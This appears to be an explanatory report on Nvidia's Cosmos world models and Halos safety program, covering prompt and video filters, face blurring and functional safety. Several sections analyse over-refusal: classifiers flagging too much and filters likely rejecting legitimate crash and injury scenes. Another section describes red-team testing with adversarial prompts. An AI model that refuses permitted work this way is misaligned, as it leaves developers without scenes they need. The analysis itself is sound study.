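# Safety measures for Nvidia's physical-AI models: the Cosmos guardrails and the Halos program

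## What Cosmos and Halos are, and the two kinds of harm they address

Cosmos is a family of AI models from the American chipmaker Nvidia that generate video of the physical world and, since 2026, movement commands for robots. Halos is Nvidia's safety program for autonomous vehicles and robots. It covers chips, system software, sensor connections, simulation tools and an inspection laboratory. The filters around Cosmos block harmful prompts and images and blur faces, while Halos is meant to keep machines from injuring people.

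### Physical AI and world foundation models

Physical AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world, as in vehicles and robots, or that developers use to train and test such machines. Nvidia's *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) defines the term more narrowly, as an AI system with sensors to observe the world and actuators (motors, brakes, grippers) to change it. A model that only generates video has no sensors or actuators, but it fits the broader definition because developers use it to train and test machines that do. Cosmos is a world foundation model, a large pre-trained model that predicts or generates how a physical scene develops, usually as video.

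The researchers write the idea as a function:

x̂(t+1) = W(x(0…t), c(t))

Here x(0…t) is the video up to the present moment, and c(t) is whatever acts on the scene next, such as a steering command or a line of text. W is the model, and x̂(t+1) is its prediction of what the camera will record next. Repeating this step produces a video of what might happen. For the first version, Nvidia cut about 100 million short clips from about 20 million hours of raw video. Driving scenes made up 11% of the training set.

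Generated worlds are useful because physical AI is hard to train in the real world. A machine that learns by acting needs recordings in which observations alternate with actions, and while it is still learning, its actions can damage the machine itself or whatever is next to it. *Cosmos 3* (2026), Nvidia's technical report on the current version, describes real-world training as slow, expensive and potentially dangerous. Training in a generated world costs less and doesn't put anyone at risk of being hit by the machine.

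Suppose a developer wants a car to handle a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars, an example from Nvidia's *How Cosmos 3 Helps Physical AI Think Before It Acts*. Ordinary road recordings contain few such moments, and staging them with real people would be dangerous. So the developer gives Cosmos a short clip or a description of the street, and Cosmos generates many versions of the scene, such as in rain, at dusk or in another city. Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), an August 2026 overview of Cosmos, lists varying the weather, lighting and location among the model's uses for vehicle training. The developer's driving model then learns from these clips alongside real footage. When the driving model is good enough, the developer installs it in a car, where it runs on DRIVE AGX, Nvidia's in-vehicle computer.

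Halos covers vehicle development from training to deployment. On its page for vehicle developers, Nvidia (2026) assigns training to its DGX computers, simulation to Cosmos and the 3D platform Omniverse, and deployment to AGX. Cosmos is therefore one of the tools in Halos, and a fault in a video it generates can affect the vehicle's safety.

### From the first release to Halos for Robotics

The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American body that accredits inspection organisations, accredited Nvidia's laboratory on 2 January 2025, according to ANAB's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17020:2012* (2025). Nvidia presented the laboratory that month at the CES trade show in Las Vegas as the DRIVE AI Systems Inspection Lab, where automotive suppliers could have their integration with Nvidia's vehicle platform inspected. It later renamed the laboratory after Halos. At the same show,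 on 6 January, Nvidia launched Cosmos, chiefly to produce synthetic training data (Nvidia, 2025). The robot makers 1X and Agility and the ride-hailing company Uber were among the first to adopt Cosmos.

Nvidia announced Halos at its GTC conference in March 2025 as a safety system for autonomous vehicles. Much of what it covered already existed. The announcement grouped Nvidia's automotive chips, its DriveOS operating system, its vehicle safety research and the new laboratory under one name.

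Cosmos 3 followed on 31 May 2026, with a formal launch in Taipei dated 1 June. On 22 June, at the Automate trade show in Chicago, Nvidia (2026) extended Halos from cars to robots under the name Halos for Robotics. On 5 November, *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (Joshi, 2026) announced further open models in the Cosmos family.

### What Cosmos 3 adds

Before Cosmos 3, Nvidia offered a different line of models for each job. Cosmos Predict generated future video, Cosmos Transfer turned inputs such as depth maps into realistic footage, and Cosmos Reason answered questions about what a video showed. Cosmos 3 does all of this in one model, adds sound, and can output actions.

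The technical report uses the example of a home robot clearing a table after dinner to argue for merging separate models. Previously, the robot would need one model to find the dishes and make a plan, a second to turn the plan into arm movements and a third to simulate what those movements would do. Cosmos 3 has two linked parts. One is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which reads text and images and writes text one token at a time. The other is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image, a video with sound or a sequence of actions remains. The diffusion model can draw on the transformer while it works, so in principle Cosmos 3 reasons about a scene before generating what comes next. The general-purpose models have 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters.

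Cosmos 3 represents an action as a short list of numbers for each step in time. A car needs nine: three for how far it has moved since the previous step and six to encode how it has turned. A single robot arm needs a tenth, for how far its gripper is open. The model can generate the video that should result from a scene and a series of actions, or work out which actions would explain a given video. It can also act as what roboticists call a policy, proposing actions based on a camera view and an instruction. Nvidia publishes versions of Cosmos 3 trained specially as policies on data from DROID, a robot-arm platform.

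With this last ability, a model's error can cause an accident more directly. An error in a generated video affects a machine indirectly, either because the machine learned from the video or because it passed a simulated test it should have failed. A policy's output can go to a robot's controller and move its arm.

### Two paths to harm

A model like Cosmos can cause harm through the content it generates. Someone might use it to make footage of graphic violence, or a video in which a real person is recognisable. Such material can harm the people who see it or appear in it, even when no vehicle or robot is involved. Content safety means preventing a model from producing harmful or illegal text, images or video. Nvidia gave the guardrails this purpose when it launched Cosmos, describing them as a means to "mitigate harmful text and images".

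A machine can also do harm by moving. Functional safety is the discipline of keeping the risk of injury from malfunctioning electronic and software systems acceptably low. A hazard is anything that could cause injury, such as a car moving towards a pedestrian. Risk combines how likely the injury is with how bad it would be, so a heavy robot arm behind a locked fence is a serious hazard that carries little risk. A safety function brings the machine to a safe state or keeps it there, for example by braking the car when something is in its way or stopping the arm when a person comes near. Engineers grade safety functions by how rigorously they have to be built and tested.

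A car can hit someone even when no part of it malfunctions, because its software can work as designed and still misjudge the scene. Safety engineers treat this as a companion problem to malfunction, called safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), and it matters a good deal for machines that learn from data.

Nvidia uses "guardrail" for two things that have little in common. For Cosmos, guardrails are filters that inspect the prompt before the model runs and then the frames it generates. In the Halos announcement, "design-time, deployment-time and validation-time guardrails" are measures at different stages of a vehicle's development.

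The pedestrian example shows why the filters do not help with the second path. Suppose the developer asks for the scene on a wet street, and in the generated clip the car brakes from 50 km/h and stops in 14 metres, which is about right for dry asphalt. On a wet road, where the tyres grip a little over half as well, the car would need about 25 metres and would still be doing about 33 km/h at the 14-metre mark. The face filter may blur the pedestrian's face, but the clip passes every check, because nothing in the prompt is objectionable and the frames contain no blood, nudity or weapons. A driving model trained on many such clips could learn to brake too late on wet roads.

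Nobody designed the filters to measure braking distances, so letting this through is not a defect. The error has to be caught in other ways, by comparing the clip with measurements from real roads, testing the trained car on a wet track, or giving the car a separate braking function that does not depend on what the driving model has learned. The same gap exists for actions. The overview from August 2026 lists a word blocklist, a text classifier, a video classifier and face blurring as the parts of the guardrail, and none of these checks whether a sequence of arm movements would strike someone.

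Nvidia acknowledges in its model card, *Cosmos 3* (2026), that the model contains no explicit physics simulator, so contact between objects, their persistence when out of sight and physical laws in general "are only approximated". The resulting faults include objects that vanish or change shape and unrealistic collisions. Quality drops further in surroundings unlike the training data and in safety-critical edge cases, which is a problem because rare and dangerous scenes are a large part of what vehicle developers want to generate. Nvidia filtered out physically implausible interactions and unsafe control sequences from the robotics and driving data used in training. This makes errors less frequent, but it does not check the finished model's output.

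All this is compatible with Nvidia's (2026) launch announcement, though the contrast is a little odd. The announcement advertised "leading physics accuracy" and first place among open models on several benchmarks, including Physics-IQ, but a model can outperform its rivals and still get a braking distance wrong.

Research from outside Nvidia suggests the problem is general. In *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate driving video to match planned vehicle paths. They found two causes of failure. First, a planner or simulator may supply impossible paths, such as two cars passing through the same spot at the same time, and the models then generate melting or distorted vehicles. Second, even when the paths are possible, the models do badly at collisions and cars leaving the road because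 they were trained mostly on recordings of safe driving.

Their remedy uses two models. The first corrects the impossible paths, and the second, which generates the video, trains on real driving mixed with 9.7 hours of crashes and other violent manoeuvres from the driving simulator CARLA. The resulting system outperformed earlier ones, most clearly on the difficult paths, which is good evidence that the usual training data causes the failure. But this evidence concerns video quality, and their example of the failure comes from a research model, DiST-4D, not from Cosmos. How much worse a car drives after learning from such clips must depend on how many bad clips there are, how much real footage goes with them and what tests the car has to pass afterwards. The danger in the braking example is a reasonable inference, but it has not been measured.

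The link is tighter when a robot uses a world model to simulate several courses of action and then carries out the one that turns out best. The first Cosmos paper points out that the model's accuracy then sets an upper limit on how well the robot can decide. The paper lists this use and the generation of training data as possibilities, but reports no experiments on either.

### Who builds the machine and who answers for it

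Nvidia supplies models, chips, software and inspections to companies that make robots and cars. It "does not make robots" itself, writes Liang (2026) in *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*, and it does not sell cars. Riccardo Mariani, Nvidia's head of industry safety, said in the March 2025 announcement that Halos lets partners choose the elements they need "to build their own unique offerings".

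Responsibility is divided the same way. Under the Cosmos 3 model card, users are responsible for the model's inputs and outputs and for integrating it safely, including any guardrails and other safety mechanisms. The card also warns against treating the output as "safety-certified decision making" and calls for further validation and a safety analysis of the whole system before the model is used to control a robot or vehicle. In the driving example, the developer is therefore responsible for noticing that the car in the clip stops too soon. These are the supplier's own terms, and who pays after an injury depends on the product-liability law of the place where it happens.

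The line is less clear in cars because Nvidia also writes driving software, called DRIVE AV. When the German testing company TÜV Rheinland assessed that system, it covered only the "generic, non-OEM-specific parts", not what the carmaker (the OEM) adds or changes.

Agility, which makes a humanoid warehouse robot named Digit, has adopted both Cosmos and Halos. It was among the first adopters of Cosmos, and its chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said at the launch that generated scenes would let the company train its models with less real-world recording. In June 2026 it became the first company to adopt Halos for Robotics. Digit works near people in factories and warehouses, for customers that include Amazon and Toyota's Canadian plants, and Agility is building Nvidia's IGX Thor computer and part of the Halos software into its system for detecting people near the robot. Agility designs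 and owns the detection system. Nvidia's laboratory will help check the robot's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity against the relevant standards, and an outside body is responsible for the final certification.

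## How Cosmos screens prompts and generated video

The pre-Guard stage of the Cosmos guardrail checks the prompt, and the post-Guard stage checks the generated frames. Suppose the developer from the driving example types "A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars on a wet street, and the car brakes hard." The sentence has to pass a blocklist and a text classifier, and a language model usually expands it along the way. The finished video then goes through a content filter, which can reject it, and a filter that blurs faces.

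### The blocklist and Aegis

The software first checks the prompt against a blocklist, a fixed list of explicit and objectionable words. It uses WordNetLemmatizer, a tool that looks words up in a lexical database of English, to reduce each word of the prompt to its root form, so that "cars" becomes "car". If any root matches a word on the list, the software rejects the whole prompt, according to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI*.

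Because the search uses word roots, one entry on the list covers a word's plural and other forms. The search also matches only whole words, according to Nvidia's *cosmos-transfer2.5-2b*, the card for an earlier Cosmos model. Otherwise, an entry for "ass" would block every prompt about an assembly line. The search ignores context, so it blocks a listed word even when the word is used in an inoffensive sense. The pedestrian prompt contains no profanity, so it goes on to the next check.

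Cosmos checks the meaning of prompts with Aegis, a language model that Nvidia built from Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard. Llama Guard is a version of the language model Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues at Nvidia (2024) took prompts from a public collection of conversations about harmful requests and had another language model, Mistral, write answers to many of them. Twelve trained annotators then labelled the results, with at least three labels for each item. They agreed about 74% of the time, so a good part of the material was open to dispute. The researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard on 11,000 of these items.

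The Aegis taxonomy has 13 main categories. Cosmos blocks prompts in 11 of them: violence, sexual content, criminal planning, weapons, substance abuse, suicide, child sexual abuse material, hatred, harassment, threats and profanity. It does not block the other two, personal information and "Needs Caution", which is for text that the annotators could not call safe or unsafe without more context. The card for the earlier model gives the number of blocked categories as 13 but lists the same 11. When Aegis puts a prompt in a blocked category, Cosmos generates nothing and displays an error message.

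The 11 categories Cosmos uses do not include "Needs Caution". Ghosh and colleagues trained two versions of the Llama Guard classifier, a permissive one that treats ambiguous text as safe and a defensive one that treats it as unsafe. Cosmos uses the defensive version, but under the Cosmos paper's rules, any prompt outside the 11 categories counts as safe. Read literally, this would let through a prompt labeled only "Needs Caution", which would partly defeat the purpose of choosing the defensive version. The paper does not clarify how Cosmos handles such prompts. This matters for road accidents, because a short description often leaves open whether anyone meant harm.

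Cosmos also uses only part of what Ghosh and colleagues proposed. Their full system runs several classifiers and gives more weight to those that human reviewers find reliable, so it can adapt when the prompts or the safety policy change. The Cosmos paper describes only one classifier and no feedback from reviewers.

### The prompt upsampler

Video models do better with long, detailed descriptions than with single sentences, so a language model called the prompt upsampler adds detail to the prompt. It might expand the pedestrian prompt with the colour of the parked cars, the height of the camera and the reflections on the road.

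Nvidia also counts this expansion as a safety measure, because its upsampler "steers clear of objectionable denotations or connotations". But the same card warns that the upsampler can add unsafe content the user did not ask for, which it calls prompt upsampler toxicity. For example, it might give the pedestrian a bleeding head wound. Pre-Guard therefore checks both the original prompt and the expanded one, according to Nvidia's documentation page *Cosmos Guardrail*. The second check is sensible, but it makes false alarms more likely, because the expanded text may be many times longer and one word on the blocklist is enough to reject it.

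For Cosmos 3, Nvidia recommends expanding short prompts into a structured format before sending them to the model. The example on the model card does this with an outside language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Nvidia's assurance about its own upsampler doesn't automatically cover outside models. How much unwanted detail the expansion adds depends on the model the developer chooses and the instructions they give it.

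### Whether newer releases still use Aegis

Nvidia's pages differ on which classifier Cosmos uses. The August 2026 overview lists Qwen3Guard in place of Aegis, but *cosmos3-nano-reasoner*, a page for one of the Cosmos 3 models, still describes Aegis. The overview is more likely to be right because it is dated and describes what ships with Cosmos 3. The guardrail text on the other page matches the card for the older Transfer model almost word for word, which suggests that someone copied it.

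Qwen3Guard comes from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Mozilla.ai's *Qwen3Guard* documentation, the model covers 119 languages and classifies content as safe, controversial or unsafe. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark paper that compares safety classifiers, reports 1.19 million training samples for Qwen3Guard and 13,997 for the first Llama Guard. Nvidia added 11,000 items to make Aegis, but Qwen3Guard's training set is still nearly fifty times as large as the combined total.

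Nvidia had its own newer text classifier, *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, which has 23 categories and covers nine languages, and it has not explained why it chose an outside model. Licensing may have been a factor, since Qwen3Guard is available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while Aegis is subject to Meta's Llama 2 licence. The change also makes it unclear again how Cosmos handles ambiguous prompts. Qwen3Guard's middle verdict, "controversial", is similar to "Needs Caution", and the overview does not specify whether Cosmos blocks prompts that receive it.

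### The video content safety filter

A harmless prompt can still produce an unsafe video, so post-Guard examines the result. Its video content safety filter works on one frame at a time. An image model called SigLIP turns the frame into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the picture shows. Pictures with similar content get similar numbers. A small neural network then sorts the embedding into one of several safe or unsafe classes. If any frame lands in an unsafe class, the filter rejects the whole video.

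To train the small network, Nvidia sampled frames from its own video collection and had a vision-language model, which takes in images and writes text, assign each one a class. It also generated videos with the Cosmos models, using prompts that covered unusual cases and categories with few examples. Human annotators labelled a portion of the data to serve as a "gold standard".

Automatic labelling provides many examples but passes on the labelling model's mistakes, which the human labels can help correct. The generated videos matter because the filter classifies generated frames, which can differ from camera footage in ways that affect the embedding. The Cosmos paper does not give the size of the human-labelled portion, so it is hard to judge how many mistakes the human labels corrected.

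The generated examples came from the first Cosmos models. According to Nvidia's *Cosmos* page on GitHub, Cosmos 3 still downloads its filters from a repository called Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail. If the video classifier in that repository has not changed, it now classifies frames from a different and much better generator. Those frames could be out of distribution, or unlike the classifier's training data, and its measured accuracy may not hold for them.

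It is also not entirely clear where the filter runs. The August overview lists it among the parts of the guardrail that are on by default. The GitHub page describes the guardrails as screening prompts and blurring faces, as does the PyPI page for *cosmos-guardrail*, a software package that users install when following the Cosmos 3 instructions. Short descriptions often leave things out, so the omission is weak evidence that the filter is missing anywhere.

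A frame-by-frame filter is simple and needs fairly little computation, but a single frame can be hard to interpret. A person shown lying on a warehouse floor may have fallen, been assaulted or lain down to rest. Some newer systems use a larger model that reasons about several kinds of input before classifying them. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) covers text, images and video, and its smaller version scored 5.3% higher than the next best system on general safety benchmarks. Those benchmarks concern harmful content, so the result does not show that such a model would handle road or factory scenes better.

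### What happens when one frame can reject a video

The any-frame rule makes the filter stricter than its accuracy on single frames would suggest. Let p be the probability that the filter flags a harmless frame, and n the number of frames. A harmless video gets through only if every frame does. If errors on different frames were independent, the probability of that would be (1 − p)^n, so the probability of rejecting a harmless video would be

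1 − (1 − p)^n

Cosmos 3 generates 189 frames by default, or about 7.9 seconds of video at 24 frames per second. With a false-alarm rate of one frame in 10,000, the filter would reject about 1.9% of harmless videos of this length. With a rate of one in 1,000, it would reject about 17%, or 26% if the videos were 300 frames long, the maximum listed on Nvidia's GitHub page.

Neighbouring frames in a real video are a twenty-fourth of a second apart and look nearly the same, so their embeddings are nearly the same too. If the filter wrongly flags frame 50, it will probably flag frame 51 as well. Errors therefore cluster in a few videos, and fewer videos contain an error than if the frames were independent. In the extreme case, where all the frames of a video are identical, the probability of wrongly rejecting it is p, the same as for a single frame.

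The truth lies somewhere in between. As a rough illustration, suppose that the frames within each second always get the same verdict and that the seconds are independent of one another. The video then behaves like eight frames instead of 189:

| False-alarm rate per frame | Harmless videos rejected, 189 independent frames | Harmless videos rejected, 8 independent seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.9% | 0.08% |
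| 0.001 | 17% | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 85% | 7.7% |

The same rule helps catch videos that really are unsafe. Suppose something unsafe is visible for one second, or 24 frames, and the filter recognises it in half of such frames. If the filter's errors were independent from frame to frame, it would almost never miss all 24. But if the frames look alike, the filter may miss them all together, and the chance of a miss could be close to one half.

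Correlation also means that an average false-alarm rate can hide large differences between kinds of scene, and this effect matters more for Nvidia's customers. Suppose that one video in 100 shows a crash, and that the filter wrongly flags 10% of the frames in crash videos and none in the rest. The average rate is then 0.001. Under the eight-second assumption, the filter rejects only 0.6% of all videos but 57% of the crash videos. A developer who wants crash videos would find the tool nearly unusable despite the low overall rate.

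### The red-team programme

Nvidia has a red team that tries to make the system produce unsafe content. By the time the Cosmos paper appeared in January 2025, the team had tested more than 10,000 prompt-video pairs. Trained annotators scored each video from 1 to 5 on several categories of harm and marked the frames where unsafe content began and ended. The team also tested each filter separately to find its weak points.

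The card for the Transfer model divides the testing into four kinds. Targeted unsafe testing uses plainly unacceptable requests that a person with no technical knowledge might type. Adversarial testing uses attack styles from the research literature, prompts from safety datasets and an automated tool called Garak. A third kind checks for unsafe content that the prompt upsampler adds. The last, accidental mishap testing, looks for harmless prompts that lead to unsafe videos. Nvidia considers this the hardest kind because there is no fixed method for finding such prompts.

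This is a substantial programme, and marking the exact frames is a good idea because it shows whether the video filter reacted to the right part of a video. But the figure of 10,000 shows only how much testing was done. Nvidia has not published how many of the unsafe prompts got through, what scores the videos received or how the results changed after it improved the filters. The figure also dates from the 2025 paper, and the pages for the Transfer and Cosmos 3 models still repeat it. The Cosmos 3 model card mentions red-team testing of generated worlds, reasoning, sound and actions but gives no results.

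All four kinds of test check for unsafe material that the filters let through, but none checks for harmless requests that the filters refuse.

### Which error rates Nvidia has published

Aegis is the only part of the original guardrail with a detailed public evaluation. Ghosh and colleagues compared its defensive and permissive versions with the Llama Guard model on which both are based. For three test sets, they report the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe and recall R is the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1. For the fourth, SimpleSafetyTests, they report the share of 100 clearly dangerous prompts that each model recognised.

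| Test set | Llama Guard | Aegis, defensive | Aegis, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's own test set (F1) | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| ToxicChat (F1) | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| OpenAI moderation set (F1) | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (share recognised) | 87% | 100% | 98% |

The defensive version does very well on obvious dangers and on Nvidia's own data, where the labels follow the policy it learned. On the OpenAI set, which contains many borderline cases, it does worse than the model it is based on. A second measure in the same evaluation, which does not depend on the cutoff between safe and unsafe, is almost identical for all three models on that set. The defensive version therefore ranks the prompts about as well as the others but uses a different cutoff, and its lower score most likely comes from flagging too much. The researchers call over-defensiveness "a big problem in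 safety systems". In a small test with 30 attack prompts, the success rate was 67% against Llama Guard and 33% against their fine-tuned version.

A developer cannot tell from an F1 score how often the filter will refuse a harmless prompt. A classifier with a score of 0.85 could have a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.77, which means it misses 23% of unsafe prompts. It could also have a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.95, which means it misses only 5% of unsafe prompts, but 23% of the prompts it flags are harmless.

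More important, the tests used conversations with chatbots. A Cosmos prompt is usually a description of a scene, not a question or a request for advice. Good results on requests for help with a crime are weak evidence that a filter can screen descriptions of traffic. Qwen3Guard has the same limitation. Its developers published scores for prompts and responses in several languages, but these also measure how well it moderates text written to or by a language model.

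Nvidia's documentation gives no error rates for the rest of the guardrail. It does not report how often the blocklist rejects harmless prompts, how often the upsampler adds unsafe content, or how often the video filter flags safe content or misses unsafe content, per frame or per video. It also gives no figure for the whole pipeline. Nvidia's *Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail*, the catalogue page for the complete set of filters, lists "Human Evaluation" as the performance metric but gives no numbers. The page does include a warning that the system may misjudge prompts and may classify toxic or indecent content as safe. Nvidia's technical report on Cosmos 3, unlike the 2025 paper, has no section on guardrails.

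Nvidia does publish such figures for other products. The *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model*, released in March 2026, checks text together with a single image. Nvidia ran it on three collections of ordinary test questions with images, assuming that all of them were harmless. The false-alarm rate was 0.1% for one collection, 2.3% for another and 5.8% for the third, which consists of questions about documents.

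These numbers cannot substitute for the missing Cosmos figures, because the Nemotron model is much larger than the Cosmos video classifier and does a different job. But the false-positive rate varied by a factor of 58 with the kind of picture, which is a good reason to measure it on road and factory scenes. Even at the lowest rate, 0.1%, the any-frame rule would reject 17% of harmless videos if the frames were independent.

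### Crashes, falls and injuries

If the pedestrian prompt were changed so that the car brakes too late and knocks the pedestrian down, it would look like a request for violence to a content filter. But it may be an ordinary request for a developer, because a safety system has to recognise accidents and the moments before them.

The need is stronger for some uses than for others. A driving model learns mainly from what happens before an impact, so a near miss will often work as well as a collision. But a camera system that calls for help when a worker falls has to learn what a person on the floor looks like. Nvidia lists both vehicle training and worker safety among the uses of Cosmos.

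The Aegis guidelines, which give some idea of what the text classifier should do, define violence as mentioning "the use of physical force to cause harm" to people, animals or property, with an exception for neutral depictions in context. Nobody in the pedestrian prompt is using force to cause harm, so a plain account of the accident should count as safe. But the definition also covers damage, destruction, and vivid, unpleasant descriptions that make a reader uncomfortable. A detailed account of an injury could fall under that last clause even if the injury is accidental. The upsampler could make this more likely, because it is meant to make descriptions more vivid before pre-Guard checks them.

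Other categories could cause similar trouble. A developer might want a scene of a drunk pedestrian staggering into the road, or of a person standing on a railway line. The guidelines on substances and suicide are mainly about encouraging or planning such things, so both scenes should pass. Developers would need to test whether the classifier applies them that carefully to scene descriptions.

The Cosmos paper gives less detail about the video stage and does not name the classes that count as unsafe. If one of them covers blood or injured people, a single frame of a realistic accident could be enough to block the whole video under the any-frame rule. A refusal at this stage also wastes more computation, because the model has already generated the video. Generation takes the largest Cosmos 3 model about 55 seconds on eight of Nvidia's H200 processors and about three minutes on two.

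There is little evidence on whether the filters accept hazard scenes in practice. The Cosmos paper includes a sample prompt about a multi-car pile-up on a foggy motorway, with "stopped and crashed vehicles", so Nvidia evidently regards crash scenes as a proper use of the model. This does not prove that the filters accept them. The caption beside the sample describes a car turning right in heavy snow, so it is unclear whether the pictured video came from that prompt, and the paper does not mention whether the guardrail was on. The prompt is also an easy case because it mentions no people or injuries. Nvidia's documentation reports no false refusals of hazard scenes and no measured refusal rate for them.

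Nvidia's filtering of its training data may add to the difficulty. The company used automatic classifiers to remove graphic violence and other harmful material from the data for Cosmos 3. The model card does not give the amount of accident footage, if any, that was removed with it. If the classifiers mistook accident footage for graphic violence, the model was trained on fewer real accidents, and even a prompt that passes every check could produce a poor video.

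Content safety plausibly conflicts with the needs of safety engineers, but nobody has shown how large the conflict is. Nvidia could measure it without much difficulty by writing a thousand prompts for accidents, near misses and falls that a safety engineer would consider legitimate, running them through the guardrail and publishing the share that each filter refuses. Until someone does this, developers have to find the refusals by trial and error. Current releases also let users switch the filters off, which removes both the refusals and the protection.

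Besides wasting time, false refusals can skew training data. If the filters remove the worst accidents from a set of training videos and nobody notices, the set will make roads and warehouses look safer than they are, and a machine trained on it will get the least practice with the situations in which people get hurt.

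## How Cosmos blurs faces, and what that protects

The last filter in post-Guard changes a video instead of rejecting it. It looks for faces in the generated frames and covers them with coarse blocks of colour. In the driving example, the pedestrian still steps out from between the parked cars with the same clothes and stride, but viewers should no longer be able to recognise the face.

### From detection to pixelation

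The filter uses RetinaFace, a neural network that draws a box around each face in a picture and gives the box a confidence score. The filter ignores boxes with low scores and boxes no larger than 20 by 20 pixels. It pixelates the area inside the remaining boxes and leaves the rest of the frame unchanged. The aim, according to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI*, is to obscure the face while "preserving the overall scene composition".

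The few lines of pixelation code in Nvidia (2025) shrink each face to a grid of 5 by 5 pixels by default, then enlarge it to its original size, leaving 25 blocks of colour. Fixing the number of blocks is a good choice because, if their size were fixed at, say, 4 pixels across, a close-up face 200 pixels across would keep 2,500 blocks and might well remain recognisable.

### How often RetinaFace misses a face

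Researchers usually test face detectors on WIDER FACE, a collection of photographs sorted into easy, medium and hard. *RetinaFace* (2019) gives an average precision of 96.3%, 95.6% and 91.4% on the three test sets. Average precision combines the share of faces a detector finds with the share of its boxes that contain a face, across all confidence cutoffs. The hard set includes many tiny faces, and the previous best result on it was 90.3%.

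That was a record in 2019, but newer detectors do better. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) lists 91.8% for RetinaFace on the hard validation pictures and 93.8% for MogFace-E, a detector from 2021. The gap is much wider when the pictures are small. At VGA resolution (640 by 480 pixels), RetinaFace drops to 64.2%, while YOLO5Face, also from 2021, reaches 86.6%. Cosmos 3 generates frames of 832 by 480 pixels by default, so the low-resolution results are more relevant. The problem is probably smaller than they suggest, though, because many faces in the shrunken pictures must be smaller than 20 pixels, and Cosmos ignores those anyway.

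A recent test on driving footage is closer to Nvidia's use. In *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026) compared their own anonymisation system with an older one that finds faces with RetinaFace. Among faces of at least 20 pixels, RetinaFace missed 38 of 225 in their own recordings (17%) and 143 of 1,136 in PP4AV, a public set of driving images (13%). Their system missed 3 in the first set and 23 in the second. It combines a model that finds objects from a text description with one that estimates the position of the body and head, but it is slow, taking about three seconds per frame on a high-end consumer graphics card, or more than nine minutes for a default Cosmos clip.

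These miss rates may not hold for Cosmos, because its confidence cutoff may be different and its faces are generated rather than filmed. The Cosmos paper specifies only "high confidence scores", and a high cutoff means fewer false detections but more missed faces.

Missing a face in a single frame is enough to reveal it, so the face filter becomes less reliable as a video gets longer, while the content filter becomes stricter. If the face filter missed a face in 5% of frames, and the misses were independent, a face on screen for one second would be visible in at least one of 24 frames 71% of the time. The real figure would be lower because misses tend to cluster in similar frames. Nvidia's documentation does not describe any step that carries a box over from one frame to the next, which would cover a face in frames where the filter missed it.

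Missed faces can matter more than the strength of the blur. Buettner and colleagues also simulated an attacker who has the original pictures and uses face-recognition software to match each blurred face to its original. With a light blur, the software matched about half the faces. With their system's strong blur, it matched 37 of 1,136 on PP4AV, and the system had failed to blur 20 of those 37.

### How close a face has to be

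The 20-pixel limit is easier to judge as a distance. For a simple camera without lens distortion, the width w of a face in pixels is

w = f × W / Z

where W is the real width of the face, Z is its distance from the camera and f is the focal length in pixels. The focal length depends on the width N of the frame and the horizontal angle of view θ:

f = (N / 2) / tan(θ / 2)

A frame 1,280 pixels wide with a 90-degree view has a focal length of 640 pixels. A face is about 0.16 m wide, so it shrinks to 20 pixels at 640 × 0.16 / 20 = 5.1 m. With a 60-degree view, the focal length is about 1,109 pixels and the distance is 8.9 m. The same calculation for the three widescreen formats that Nvidia lists for Cosmos 3 gives these limits:

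| Frame width | 60-degree view | 90-degree view | 120-degree view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 pixels | 8.9 m | 5.1 m | 3.0 m |
| 832 pixels (default) | 5.8 m | 3.3 m | 1.9 m |
| 320 pixels | 2.2 m | 1.3 m | 0.7 m |

The last column matters for cars because Nvidia used a 120-degree view when it evaluated generated driving videos for the first Cosmos paper. The car in the earlier example starts to brake 14 metres from a pedestrian. At that distance, even with the 90-degree view and the largest frame, the pedestrian's face is about 7 pixels wide. The filter does not blur it until the car is about 5 metres away.

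The filter therefore often does nothing in traffic scenes. In the driving images that Buettner and colleagues annotated, 36% of faces were smaller than 20 pixels, and in PP4AV the share was 68%. The Buettner images are 2,200 pixels wide, so the share would be higher in lower-resolution Cosmos video from a similar camera.

Still, the limit is defensible. The pupils of a face 20 pixels wide are less than 8 pixels apart, and Buettner and colleagues cite research in which people did no better than chance at recognising strangers whose pupils were 10 pixels apart. They add that this doesn't guarantee that acquaintances or software would fail too. In another of their tests, face-recognition software tried to match 118 faces, all at least 20 pixels in size, to pictures of the same people taken five frames later. It matched 22 when the faces were clear and 3 when they were blurred, while guessing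 would have matched one. Faces smaller than 20 pixels should be even harder to match.

A lower limit would also damage more of the scene. Buettner and colleagues use a limit of 8 pixels. When they removed it, their system protected 37 more faces in PP4AV, but it blurred 34,638 places by mistake, up from 6,439. Nvidia's limit is therefore reasonable, but the company's description of its blurring is not quite accurate. On the page for one Cosmos 3 model, Nvidia promises to "detect and blur all faces" but gives the 20-pixel limit two sentences later.

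### Invented faces and real ones

Nvidia's first reason for the filter is to obscure facial features. This protects privacy when a generated face resembles a real person, either because a user asked for a public figure or because the model reproduced someone from its training data. Blurring the face of a pedestrian Cosmos invented protects nobody's privacy, because it belongs to no one.

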